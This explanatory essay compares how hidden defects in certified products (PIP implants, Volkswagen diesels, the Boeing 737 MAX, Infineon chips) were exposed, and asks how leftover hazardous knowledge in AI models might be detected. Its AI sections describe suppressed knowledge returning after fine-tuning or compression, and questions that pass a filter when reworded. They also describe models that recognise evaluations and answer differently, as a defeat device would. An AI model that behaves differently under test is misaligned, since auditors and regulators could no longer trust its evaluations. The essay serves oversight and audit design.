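# How hidden product defects were found despite clean certificates, and what could expose hazardous knowledge left in AI models

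## Why a certified product can still hide a defect

A product certificate is a formal statement by a regulator or an approved body that a product, or the process that makes it, meets a standard. Breast implants, diesel cars, internet routers and the chips in identity cards are all sold with such certificates, because few buyers could inspect the products themselves. Some of these products have still had hidden defects, faults that the certificate ruled out but the required checks missed. The people who exposed these defects were often outside the certification process: patients, university researchers, investors who had bet against the company, reporters, and employees of the manufacturer.

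AI models raise a related problem. Their developers try to exclude, or later remove, knowledge that would help a user make a biological or chemical weapon. Outsiders have no simple way to check claims that these efforts have succeeded. The record of certified products suggests which checks might work.

### What a certificate asserts

A certificate usually covers less than buyers suppose. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, examined failures under the Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of IT products, drawing partly on his own work in a testing laboratory. Such a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against requirements in the vendor's own claim document, and that a national authority reviewed the laboratory's work. It does not cover the next software version, other settings, or any feature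 the vendor left outside the evaluation, which can include the features customers use most.

A certificate may be issued by a public agency or an approved organisation, and the manufacturer often has a say in who does the checking. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. In Europe, a medical device manufacturer picks a "notified body" from a Europe-wide list, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (Afssaps, 2012), the French regulator's account of its dealings with one implant maker. In the United States, carmakers must themselves certify that their vehicles will meet emissions limits, and must test vehicles again after production, according to Yacobucci's report to Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then tests only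 a few dozen vehicles a year in its own surveillance programme.

Economists who study security blame weak evaluations on vendors paying the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. But an honest evaluator can complete every required step and still miss a fault, often because of the kind of check the rules prescribe.

A process audit checks documents, procedures and records, while a product test measures the finished product. The European regime for breast implants relied heavily on process audits. The notified body reviewed the design file, audited the manufacturer's quality system, issued a certificate for each, and generally repeated the audit once a year. Patel describes a product test in which a vendor's document lists twelve encryption methods, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds nine, a discrepancy that reading the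 documents would not have revealed.

Procedure audits and product tests each partly cover the other's weakness. An audit of a factory's procedures applies to every unit made there, but only if the factory actually follows them. A product test can contradict the paperwork, but only for the sampled units, on the day of the test, and for the property the tester chose to measure.

### Four ways a defect survives

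*The manufacturer changes the product after approval.* Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a different gel from the one it had declared to the authorities. The rules required manufacturers to report any change in raw materials to their notified body beforehand, so this safeguard depended on the manufacturer reporting itself. Honest changes also cause problems. When a vendor issues a security patch for a certified router, the owner must either give up the certified version or keep its known flaw.

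*The product behaves differently under test.* Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected an emissions test and switched on emissions controls that stayed off on the road. Patel describes a milder, legal form of the problem in security testing. Some tests require the device to malfunction on command, so the vendor supplies a modified build, and the laboratory tests something slightly different from what customers receive.

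*The required test does not check for the defect.* Chips from the German manufacturer Infineon held high-level security certificates while they generated weak encryption keys. The prescribed vulnerability analysis missed this flaw. An evaluation method cannot include a test for a weakness that nobody has thought of yet.

*The records are false.* Staff at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu falsified data from safety tests that the company's certification relied on. PIP's manufacturing files were also false, naming a gel that was not in the implants.

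The way to find a hidden defect depends on how it got past certification. If the records are false, auditing them again achieves little. A laboratory that buys the product in a shop and analyses it can catch an undeclared change of material, but it will miss software that recognises the standard test unless it tests the product in a different way. A fault that the required test does not measure will stay hidden until someone runs a test that does measure it, or until the fault causes harm.

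### Who finds the defect

A detection channel is a route by which a hidden defect comes to light, such as an employee's report, a cluster of injuries or an outside laboratory's measurement. The first detector is the person or organization whose action began the exposure. The public often remembers someone else, because the person who discovers a fault is frequently not the one who makes it public.

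People confuse whoever discovered a defect with whoever publicized it, because the publicity is more visible. The Volkswagen affair became news when the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. But neither the carmaker's own follow-up tests nor the agency's surveillance had indicated a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University, under contract to a non-profit research group, had measured the excess emissions and alerted the regulators. Dating the discovery from the EPA's notice wrongly credits the regulator and understates how long the defect had been in public view. The research group had commissioned the investigation after earlier reports that some European diesels passed their tests but emitted far more on the road. Naming the first detector therefore takes some judgement about which action started the exposure.

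### Hazardous knowledge in AI models

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on an enormous collection of documents. Hazardous knowledge is information or skill in the model that would seriously help a user make a biological, chemical or similar weapon, or attack computer systems. Where to draw the boundary is a policy choice for the developer or regulator, and it determines what would count as a defect. For example, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a developer who wants a model to "forget" bomb-making should block only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them.

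Developers have two main approaches. Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. Unlearning means changing a model after training so that it no longer holds or shows the chosen knowledge. Some unlearning methods make particular answers less probable, and others scramble the model's internal activity whenever a chosen topic comes up. Others overwrite particular facts with substitutes or train the model to reply that it does not know. According to Yoon and colleagues, researchers also use the term "unlearning" for filters on a model's inputs and outputs, although these filters don't change the model's weights.

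Most of these methods aim at suppression, which stops a model from showing knowledge that it still stores. Removal would take the knowledge out of the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by specialists in machine learning, law and policy, explains why removal is hard. A developer can delete an entry from a database, but a model's weights contain no separate entry for each fact that someone could cleanly locate and cut out. When researchers speak of removal, they therefore usually mean training a new model on data without the unwanted documents, which is often too expensive for today's largest models.

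Retraining on filtered data also has limits, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. Similarly, a model trained without a particular weapons document might piece together part of its content from ordinary science.

Researchers call knowledge that remains in a model after an attempt to remove it residual knowledge. They look for it with recovery tests, which train or probe the model to see whether the missing knowledge returns, and it often does. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), an analysis of 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers, gives indirect evidence of how often unlearning only suppresses knowledge. The researchers identified the internal features a model used to recognise a supposedly forgotten class of image, then strengthened those features while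 the model ran. With most of the methods, the model largely regained its ability to recognise the class. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the rates may not carry over, but the experiment shows that a model can fail a question while still containing the information needed to answer it.

### The four ways applied to a model

AI models routinely change after approval. A developer may train a model further or compress it by storing its weights with less precision, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a small amount of extra training, or ordinary compression, brought back suppressed information that researchers had assumed was gone. An examiner's correct finding about one version may therefore not hold for the version in use a month later.

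A model can also behave differently under test. It may give no useful answer to a question as the examiners word it, but answer when a user rewords it or asks in another language. It may also detect signs of an evaluation and change its answers. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars do this in tests, but a model can do it without anyone intending to deceive, because a developer who trains a model until it scores badly on one set of questions may have taught it little more than to fail those questions.

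The gap between what tests measure and what a certificate would claim is probably the most serious of the four, since it can arise without dishonesty or a later change. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, has questions on biological, chemical and cyber security topics, and researchers treat a lower score after unlearning as success. But a low score shows only that the model did not give the right answers, and a model that refused every question would also score low. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the benchmark measures suppression of a capability.

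Finally, the records may be false. A developer could misstate which documents it filtered out, or report only the favourable test runs. An auditor working from the developer's files would have trouble noticing, much as PIP's auditors could read a design file that described the approved gel.

### What assurance exists in December 2026

No regulator certifies that hazardous knowledge is absent from an AI model. The closest American measures are an audit law that has not yet taken effect and a set of voluntary promises, and neither provides for such a certificate. The question for AI is therefore who would find out if a regulator or an approved body one day incorrectly certified that a developer had removed certain knowledge.

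Illinois has the strongest legal duty. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. California and New York also regulate these companies but have no equivalent duty, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Illinois duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

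Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer selects and pays the auditor, as in product certification. The developer may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

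The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, chiefly by writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capability. The auditor must assess internal controls and sign the results, but the audit provisions do not require any measurement of the model. In the terms used for products, Illinois has mandated a process audit. An auditor may still choose to run tests, and if a developer promises tests in its framework, the auditor would check whether it ran them.

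The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, also includes outside auditors. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats; an internal team to check that the monitoring works; an independent external auditor or evaluator; and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, but Trump called it morally binding.

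The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors would presumably apply those standards, yet they could be hired before the standards exist. As Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because they are to assess whether controls on the models work, they might also test the models themselves, which the Illinois law does not require, though the published commitments leave this open.

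Under a June 2026 executive order, the federal government also offers to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Participation is voluntary. As of September, the government had not published the framework for these reviews, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Outsiders therefore could not check the framework to see whether reviewers look for hazardous knowledge left in a model.

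### "Certified removal" in machine learning

Computer scientists already use the phrase "certified removal" for something else, a mathematical guarantee about deleting training examples. No regulator is involved. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, devised it for cases such as a person who asks a company to delete their photographs after the company has trained a model on them. Suppose that D is the training data, x is one example in it, A is the training procedure, M is the removal procedure, and T is any set of models that might result. Then M achieves certified removal at level ε if, for every choice of T, D and x,

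e^(−ε) ≤ P( M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T ) / P( A(D∖x) ∈ T ) ≤ e^ε

The upper probability is for a model that learned from x and then went through removal. The lower one is for a model trained on D∖x, the training data without x. When ε is close to zero, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart. At ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5 percent more likely after removal than it would have been without x. Retraining from scratch without x gives ε = 0.

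Guo and colleagues proved that a method requiring less computation meets the definition for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. Their method adjusts the weights once and uses random noise added during training to mask any remaining trace. In the worst case, the leftover error grows in proportion to the number of examples removed. Later work such as *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) extends the theory, but it too is about deleting chosen data points from statistical estimators.

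Certified removal is poorly suited to hazardous knowledge because someone must first identify the examples to delete. Knowledge of how to make a toxic substance may be spread over textbooks, journal articles and forum posts, many of them harmless on their own, and nobody has a complete list. The guarantee is also only that the model will resemble one that never trained on the deleted examples, and that model may have learned the same thing from other sources. Even if a developer removed a virology paper exactly (ε = 0), the model could still reproduce the paper's findings from fifty others that describe them.

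## Defects revealed by injuries and crashes

Some hidden defects are found because the product hurts people. A patient's ruptured implant or an aircraft crash leads people to look for the cause, even if nobody suspected a defect beforehand. The French implant maker PIP had been using its undeclared gel for more than seven years when ruptures exposed it.

### The declared gel and the real one

PIP's approved file listed a medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil, but the company filled most of its implants with a gel of its own. At least 90 percent of that gel was silicone oil from distributors of industrial chemicals, and about 8 percent was a second, reactive oil. The remaining 1 or 2 percent was a hardening mixture that electronics firms use to protect components. None of these materials was intended for medical use, according to Afssaps, the French regulator. PIP had no written procedure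 for making the gel, so its quality varied between batches. From mid-2007, the company also left out a shell layer that reduced seepage.

Criminal investigators dated the substitution to October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told inspectors that he had always used his own gel in two of the product lines. Either way, an early product test missed it. In June 2001 the regulator asked PIP itself to supply five implants, and the regulator's laboratory found only NuSil gel in them. By the time the laboratory summed up its results in April 2003, PIP had changed the gel.

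PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. TÜV made 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never noted a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved materials from its computer records, and employees hid the materials when they learned an audit was coming. TÜV's last audit ended on 27 January 2010, seven weeks before the regulator discovered the fraud, and found the quality system compliant.

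### From the first ruptures to the inspection

PIP sold 69,383 silicone implants in France from 2001 until the regulator stopped sales in March 2010, according to *PIP Breast Implants* (2013), a report by ANSM, the agency that replaced Afssaps. The table shows annual sales and the ruptures reported to the regulator. PIP sold 1,410 implants in the first three months of 2010.

| Year | Implants sold in France | Ruptures reported by health professionals | Ruptures reported by PIP |
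|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,572 | 3 | 0 |
| 2002 | 8,339 | 3 | 0 |
| 2003 | 9,744 | 1 | 6 |
| 2004 | 8,996 | 5 | 0 |
| 2005 | 7,460 | 4 | 12 |
| 2006 | 7,929 | 4 | 24 |
| 2007 | 8,042 | 5 | 84 |
| 2008 | 7,251 | 21 | 120 |
| 2009 | 5,640 | 29 | 124 |

ANSM used sales figures to estimate how many women had the implants. It assumed that 80 percent of the implants went to cosmetic patients, at two each, and 20 percent to women having reconstructive surgery, at an average of 1.26 each. That gave 38,766 women, which the agency lowered to 30,000 because some women had replaced one PIP implant with another. PIP sold nearly a million implants worldwide.

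A surgeon at a clinic in Marseille raised the alert that mattered most. On 17 July 2008 he reported an implant that had ruptured after eight months and asked PIP to recall the batch. By late October he had decided to stop using the company's implants. In November he emailed the regulator about quality problems with implants from two manufacturers, without naming them, and received no answer. In October 2009 he sent a registered letter listing 13 destroyed PIP implants and three inflammatory reactions. The regulator replied on 3 March 2010.

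The regulator's own statistics showed only weak signs of a problem. It calculated rupture rates from health professionals' reports and annual sales figures, which arrived months after the year ended, so it noticed the 2008 increase only in the summer of 2009. At the end of 2009, PIP's cumulative rate was 0.107 percent, higher than most brands' but lower than the 0.121 percent of a competitor, Sebbin. Including PIP's own reports would have produced a far higher rate. But only two of the seven other manufacturers reported ruptures at all, so the regulator left manufacturers' reports out of the comparison and treated PIP's large numbers as over-reporting.

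On 26 November 2009 an outside expert forwarded the agency photographs of containers of a raw material that was not NuSil's. One label had PIP's name and town on it. Two weeks later the agency's director-general told his staff that a surgeon in Paris and several colleagues had seen unusually early ruptures.

The regulator summoned PIP to a meeting on 18 December. The company argued that higher sales explained the extra reports and that its rupture rate was similar to its competitors'. In fact, its annual French sales had been falling, although the number of implants in patients was still growing. PIP answered further requests in December and January with documents that named only NuSil gel. In February the regulator's staff noticed that parts of the file did not match and decided to inspect.

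The inspection division did not yet suspect fraud and gave PIP five days' notice of its inspection of 16 to 18 March 2010. On the second day, the inspector and a specialist found that PIP was using undeclared raw materials. On 29 March, the agency suspended the sale, export and use of the implants.

The surgeon was arguably the first to detect the problem, but ruptures alone could not have shown that the gel was at fault, because a weak shell, a bad weld or a surgeon's needle can also cause an implant to fail. ANSM attributes the inspection to the surgeon's alert, the rise in reports and the fruitless discussions with PIP. Afssaps's earlier, fuller account adds the photographs, one of which the inspector received the day before the visit. The injuries gave the agency a reason to inspect the factory, where it knew from the photographs what to look for.

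### Why the signal worked, and why it was slow

Four conditions made the ruptures informative. PIP had sold tens of thousands of similar implants, so there could be enough failures to form a pattern. A rupture was recognisable and usually led to another operation. Several competitors sold comparable implants, which gave some idea of the normal rupture rate. A single agency collected the reports.

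Each condition held only in part. Surgeons expect some implants to rupture, and a surgeon who sees three failures cannot tell whether the product is defective or the failures are due to chance. The ruptures that women had reported by the end of 2012 had occurred 6.3 years after surgery on average, so a defect that began in 2002 would have become apparent mainly towards the end of the decade. PIP also asked surgeons to return ruptured implants, which left physical evidence with the company under suspicion.

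The largest obstacle was under-reporting, when people who see an incident do not tell the authority. From 2001 to March 2010, 62 hospitals and clinics reported 117 incidents with PIP implants. From then until the end of 2011, 146 hospitals and clinics reported 1,294. No patient or patients' group had reported anything before the suspension. In 2006, 28 complaints against PIP reached a court in Nottingham, but neither the French nor the British health authorities knew of them.

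By the end of 2009, health professionals had told Afssaps of 78 ruptures of PIP implants, and they later reported 85 more that had happened by then. Afssaps calculated that including these would have raised PIP's cumulative rupture rate to about 0.23 percent, nearly twice the highest rate of any competitor. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because publicity led surgeons to search their records for PIP failures but not for those of other brands. Still, doubling such a small count would have made the trend much harder to dismiss in 2009.

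A survey the agency began in May 2010 suggests that even the corrected rate was far too low. Eleven surgeons who had implanted 10,924 PIP devices counted 130 ruptures, or 1.2 percent, with individual rates from zero to 10 percent. The agency had chosen heavy users and frequent reporters, so the average may not represent France as a whole, but the spread is consistent with a gel that varied from batch to batch. By the end of 2012, ANSM had counted 3,263 ruptured implants detected through symptoms or ultrasound scans.

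### Should the certifier have found it?

TÜV argued, in effect, that an auditor doing its ordinary job could not have detected the fraud. It said European rules required it to audit the quality system, and that it needed to test implants, make surprise visits or reconcile the accounts only if something suggested a defective product. Incident reports did not go to TÜV, and PIP's rupture rate had been in line with other brands until late in the decade. To check the gel purchases, an auditor would have had to pick out one material from many, calculate how much each product line needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV was also a victim of the fraud, and in 2016 an appeal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for aggravated fraud and for swindling TÜV.

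French courts at first disagreed about TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in November 2013, and a civil court in Paris then found no proven fault, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In July 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon judgment. By then TÜV had already paid about €5.8 million in provisional compensation.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Schmitt that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Cour de cassation applied this rule in October 2018 and ordered a retrial (Hielard and Taix, 2018). The case went to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

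The dispute was then about whether TÜV had been shown such a sign, and the best evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP had deleted the industrial materials from these records but had not falsified the entries for NuSil gel. Its purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004, and they told criminal investigators that verifying supplies was one of the first steps of an audit.

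In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability in a separate group of cases (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The court reasoned that the mismatch justified an unannounced visit, which would necessarily have exposed the substitution, and that a simple question to NuSil would have confirmed it. Three months later the Paris court also held TÜV liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, which excluded several hundred claimants.

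On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of liability final. It also quashed part of the Aix judgment as contradictory, because that court had held TÜV liable from April 2001 for discrepancies that dated from 2004. The same day it quashed the Paris time limit and a Versailles ruling against more than 200 women living in Sweden. It sent all these cases to the appeal court in Lyon to decide the remaining issues. TÜV's lawyer said that thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way.

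Later rulings have taken the same position. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two, from January and June 2024, which held that a certifier can be liable for not making inspections that could have revealed the defect, whether unannounced or prompted by the facts. Meanwhile, the European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices had changed the duty by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with a test of sampled products. The medical journal Prescrire warned in 2023 that the certifiers' stronger powers would take years to have an effect.

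The regulator, Afssaps, had less confidence in surprise visits than the courts did. It doubted that an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud, and its own successful inspection was announced. The purchasing records are a stronger basis for blaming TÜV, because an auditor could have exposed the fraud without luck or laboratory tests by comparing the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made.

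### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under-reporting is hardly a problem with aircraft crashes, and investigators can usually determine the cause. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had entered service in 2017, killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

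Divers found the first aircraft's flight data recorder within days. Its data showed that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added the software, MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure that angle, and on Flight 610 the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it.

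The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX while delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the cockpit alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. During development, Boeing had increased how far one MCAS activation could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not learn of the system's wider role, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff.

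The recorder exposed MCAS within weeks, but the FAA left the MAX in service. While Boeing rewrote the software, the FAA ordered airlines in November 2018 to give pilots instructions based on an existing procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself. The procedure looked adequate because another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. A US House of Representatives committee later revealed that an internal FAA analysis in December had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged the risk acceptable for the months the fix would take.

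China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed. The FAA did so on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking and a part from the wreckage indicated that the two flights had ended in a similar way. The first crash had been enough to find the fault, but regulators accepted only after the second that trained pilots who had been told what to do could still lose control. The FAA's grounding came four and a half months after the first crash, while PIP's suspension came 20 months after the Marseille surgeon's first report.

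### Medicines withdrawn after approval

Medicines provide a much larger set of cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed products that manufacturers or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. Most had passed some form of official review before sale. They were most often withdrawn because of liver damage.

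In 72 percent of the cases, the supporting evidence was anecdotal, meaning doctors' descriptions of individual patients with no comparison group. The median time between the first report of the harmful reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. The middle half of the products took between one and 15 years, and the delay did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

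Case reports can therefore lead to the withdrawal of a dangerous product, even though they rank low as scientific evidence. The review includes only withdrawn medicines, so it cannot show how often case reports fail to do this. It also cannot show that every withdrawal was right. Case reports work best when the harm is striking and otherwise uncommon, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy adult. A medicine that causes additional heart attacks is harder to catch, because many patients would have had one anyway. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004 after a randomised trial compared the number of heart attacks and strokes in patients taking the drug with the number in patients taking a placebo.

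### Harm that reports miss or misattribute

Injury reports have an advantage over laboratory results because the defect has already mattered in actual use. Enough reports also give some idea of its scale, but even a large number does not establish a cause. After a woman with PIP implants died of a rare lymphoma in November 2011, the publicity brought in many reports of other cancers. France's national cancer institute found no higher risk than with other implants. By the end of 2012, ANSM had received 64 reports of breast cancer in women with PIP implants, and the experts it relied on did not attribute them to the product. Breast cancer is common enough that any group of 30,000 women would include many cases.

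Other harm goes unnoticed, as when silicone seeps through an intact implant shell without causing symptoms or showing up on scans. Of 10,900 French women who had their implants removed as a precaution, 21 percent had a rupture, seepage or some other problem that earlier examinations had missed. Nobody would have reported those cases if the regulator had not already exposed the defect.

Even a known injury may be impossible to connect to a particular product. In 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not establish that they had received the product model that TÜV had certified. Harm that began with an AI model's answer would be even harder to trace to that model.

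## Defects revealed by independent measurement

Some defects cause harm that nobody can trace to a product. Nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust form smog and can set off asthma attacks, but no doctor could link an attack to one make of car, so someone had to measure the exhaust. Measurement can also find a defect before it is known to have harmed anyone, as it did with Infineon's security chips. The cars and the chips had passed official tests for years, and outsiders found the faults by testing them in ways that the official procedures did not.

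### Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to tell European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in everyday driving. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that European diesels emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limits of nitrogen oxides on the road. American limits were stricter, and the ICCT hoped that diesels sold in the United States would show that low emissions were feasible, according to *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, a set of slides by Thiruvengadam, one of the researchers involved. The ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received a contract for $69,387.

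The team tested three cars between March and May 2013: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and sampled the exhaust on five routes in California, including a motorway, the centres of three cities and a mountain road. The Passat also covered about 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle. Meanwhile, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, ran the official test on the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory. In that laboratory test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

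*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results and identified the three cars only by letter. The limit for each car was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

| Car | Official cycle in the laboratory | Five routes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
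| Volkswagen Passat | Under 40 percent of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The researchers had ruled out several innocent explanations. They scanned each car's computer for fault codes and found none. They ran the portable instruments alongside the laboratory's equipment to check their accuracy. Diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides when they start cold, but the road trips began with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower on the road than in the laboratory. The Jetta emitted 19 to 90 percent more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, far too little to explain a fifteenfold excess.

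None of this established fraud, and the team had not been looking for it. Thiruvengadam wrote that the university "did not find any defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that switches off emissions controls, and that testing three cars could not have revealed one. The Passat met the limit on flat stretches of highway at a steady speed, so its emissions were not always high outside the laboratory. The BMW met the American limit on most roads, which showed that a diesel could do so and that the instruments could record low emissions in traffic. But it too failed badly on the mountain road, so a high reading outside the laboratory is weak evidence of cheating by itself. Later in 2014, a study by ICCT (2014) combined the American data with measurements of European models, 15 cars in all. Other makes also exceeded the limits on the road, but when Yacobucci wrote in September 2015, regulators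 had accused only Volkswagen in the affair.

### Why a different test was necessary

According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During the test, the car runs on rollers and follows a known speed schedule, and nobody steers.

If the researchers had repeated the official cycle with better instruments, the result would still have been a pass, only measured more precisely. To check a certificate, a tester has to change the certification test in a way that the product or its maker has not prepared for. The same is true when testing AI models that suspect they are being tested. Regulators knew about defeat devices long before this case. Yacobucci lists American cases going back to 1973, including one against Volkswagen, but the routine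 checks still missed the software.

The principle also explains how CARB caught the company's attempted repair. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen learned of the university's results in March 2014, two months before the final report. Thiruvengadam quotes an internal email from Oliver Schmidt, who oversaw the company's environmental compliance in America: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults had caused the high readings, and in December 2014 it notified them of a voluntary recall to correct the software. Prosecutors later alleged that the company knew the recall would leave the defeat device in place, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016).

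CARB tested recalled cars from May 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. In one laboratory test, which ran a single part of the official cycle over and over, nitrogen oxides rose as the test went on, even though the exhaust system was hot enough to remove them. None of the faults that Volkswagen proposed could explain the results. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it gave an adequate explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to staff of both agencies that the cars had a defeat device, according to a letter from CARB (2015).

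The EPA's notice followed on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says it covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, which emitted up to 40 times the limit. The defect had lasted about seven years. The admission came 28 months after the road tests ended and nearly 16 months after the final report. The measurement was quick and cheap, and most of the delay arose because the manufacturer disputed what the results meant. The university could not have ended that dispute, because it had no power to withhold approval from the following year's cars.

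By November 2015, CARB had used unconventional driving cycles to find the same behaviour in the larger engines of an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. By then the number of affected vehicles in the United States had reached about 590,000, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In its plea agreement, the company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true.

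The regulators changed their methods within days of the notice. The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks on 25 September 2015, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and an official said the agency would not tell carmakers what the new tests were. CARB also told manufacturers to expect tests beyond those used for the original certification. Europe, China, India and South Korea now require tests in real driving as well. A road test with published rules could also become predictable, which is a good reason to keep some tests secret.

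### The Infineon chips

Infineon's case involved no known deception. The company makes secure elements, small chips that hold a secret number, called a private key, and use it to sign digital messages without revealing it. Such chips are found in electronic passports, computers and the YubiKey, a device people plug in to prove their identity when logging in to a website. The weak encryption keys described earlier came from ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's software that researchers published in 2017. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) revealed another flaw, which he estimated had existed for more than 14 years and gone undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the highest or second-highest level of vulnerability analysis.

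Thomas Roche works at NinjaLab, a small security laboratory in Montpellier, France. His method was to measure how long the chip spent on one step of a calculation. To sign a message, the chip picks a new random number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here d is the private key, h is a short digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a fixed public number. "Mod N" means taking the remainder after division by N, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k under that rule. Someone who has the message and its signature knows everything in the equation except k and d. Anyone who learns k can rearrange it to get the private key:

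d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

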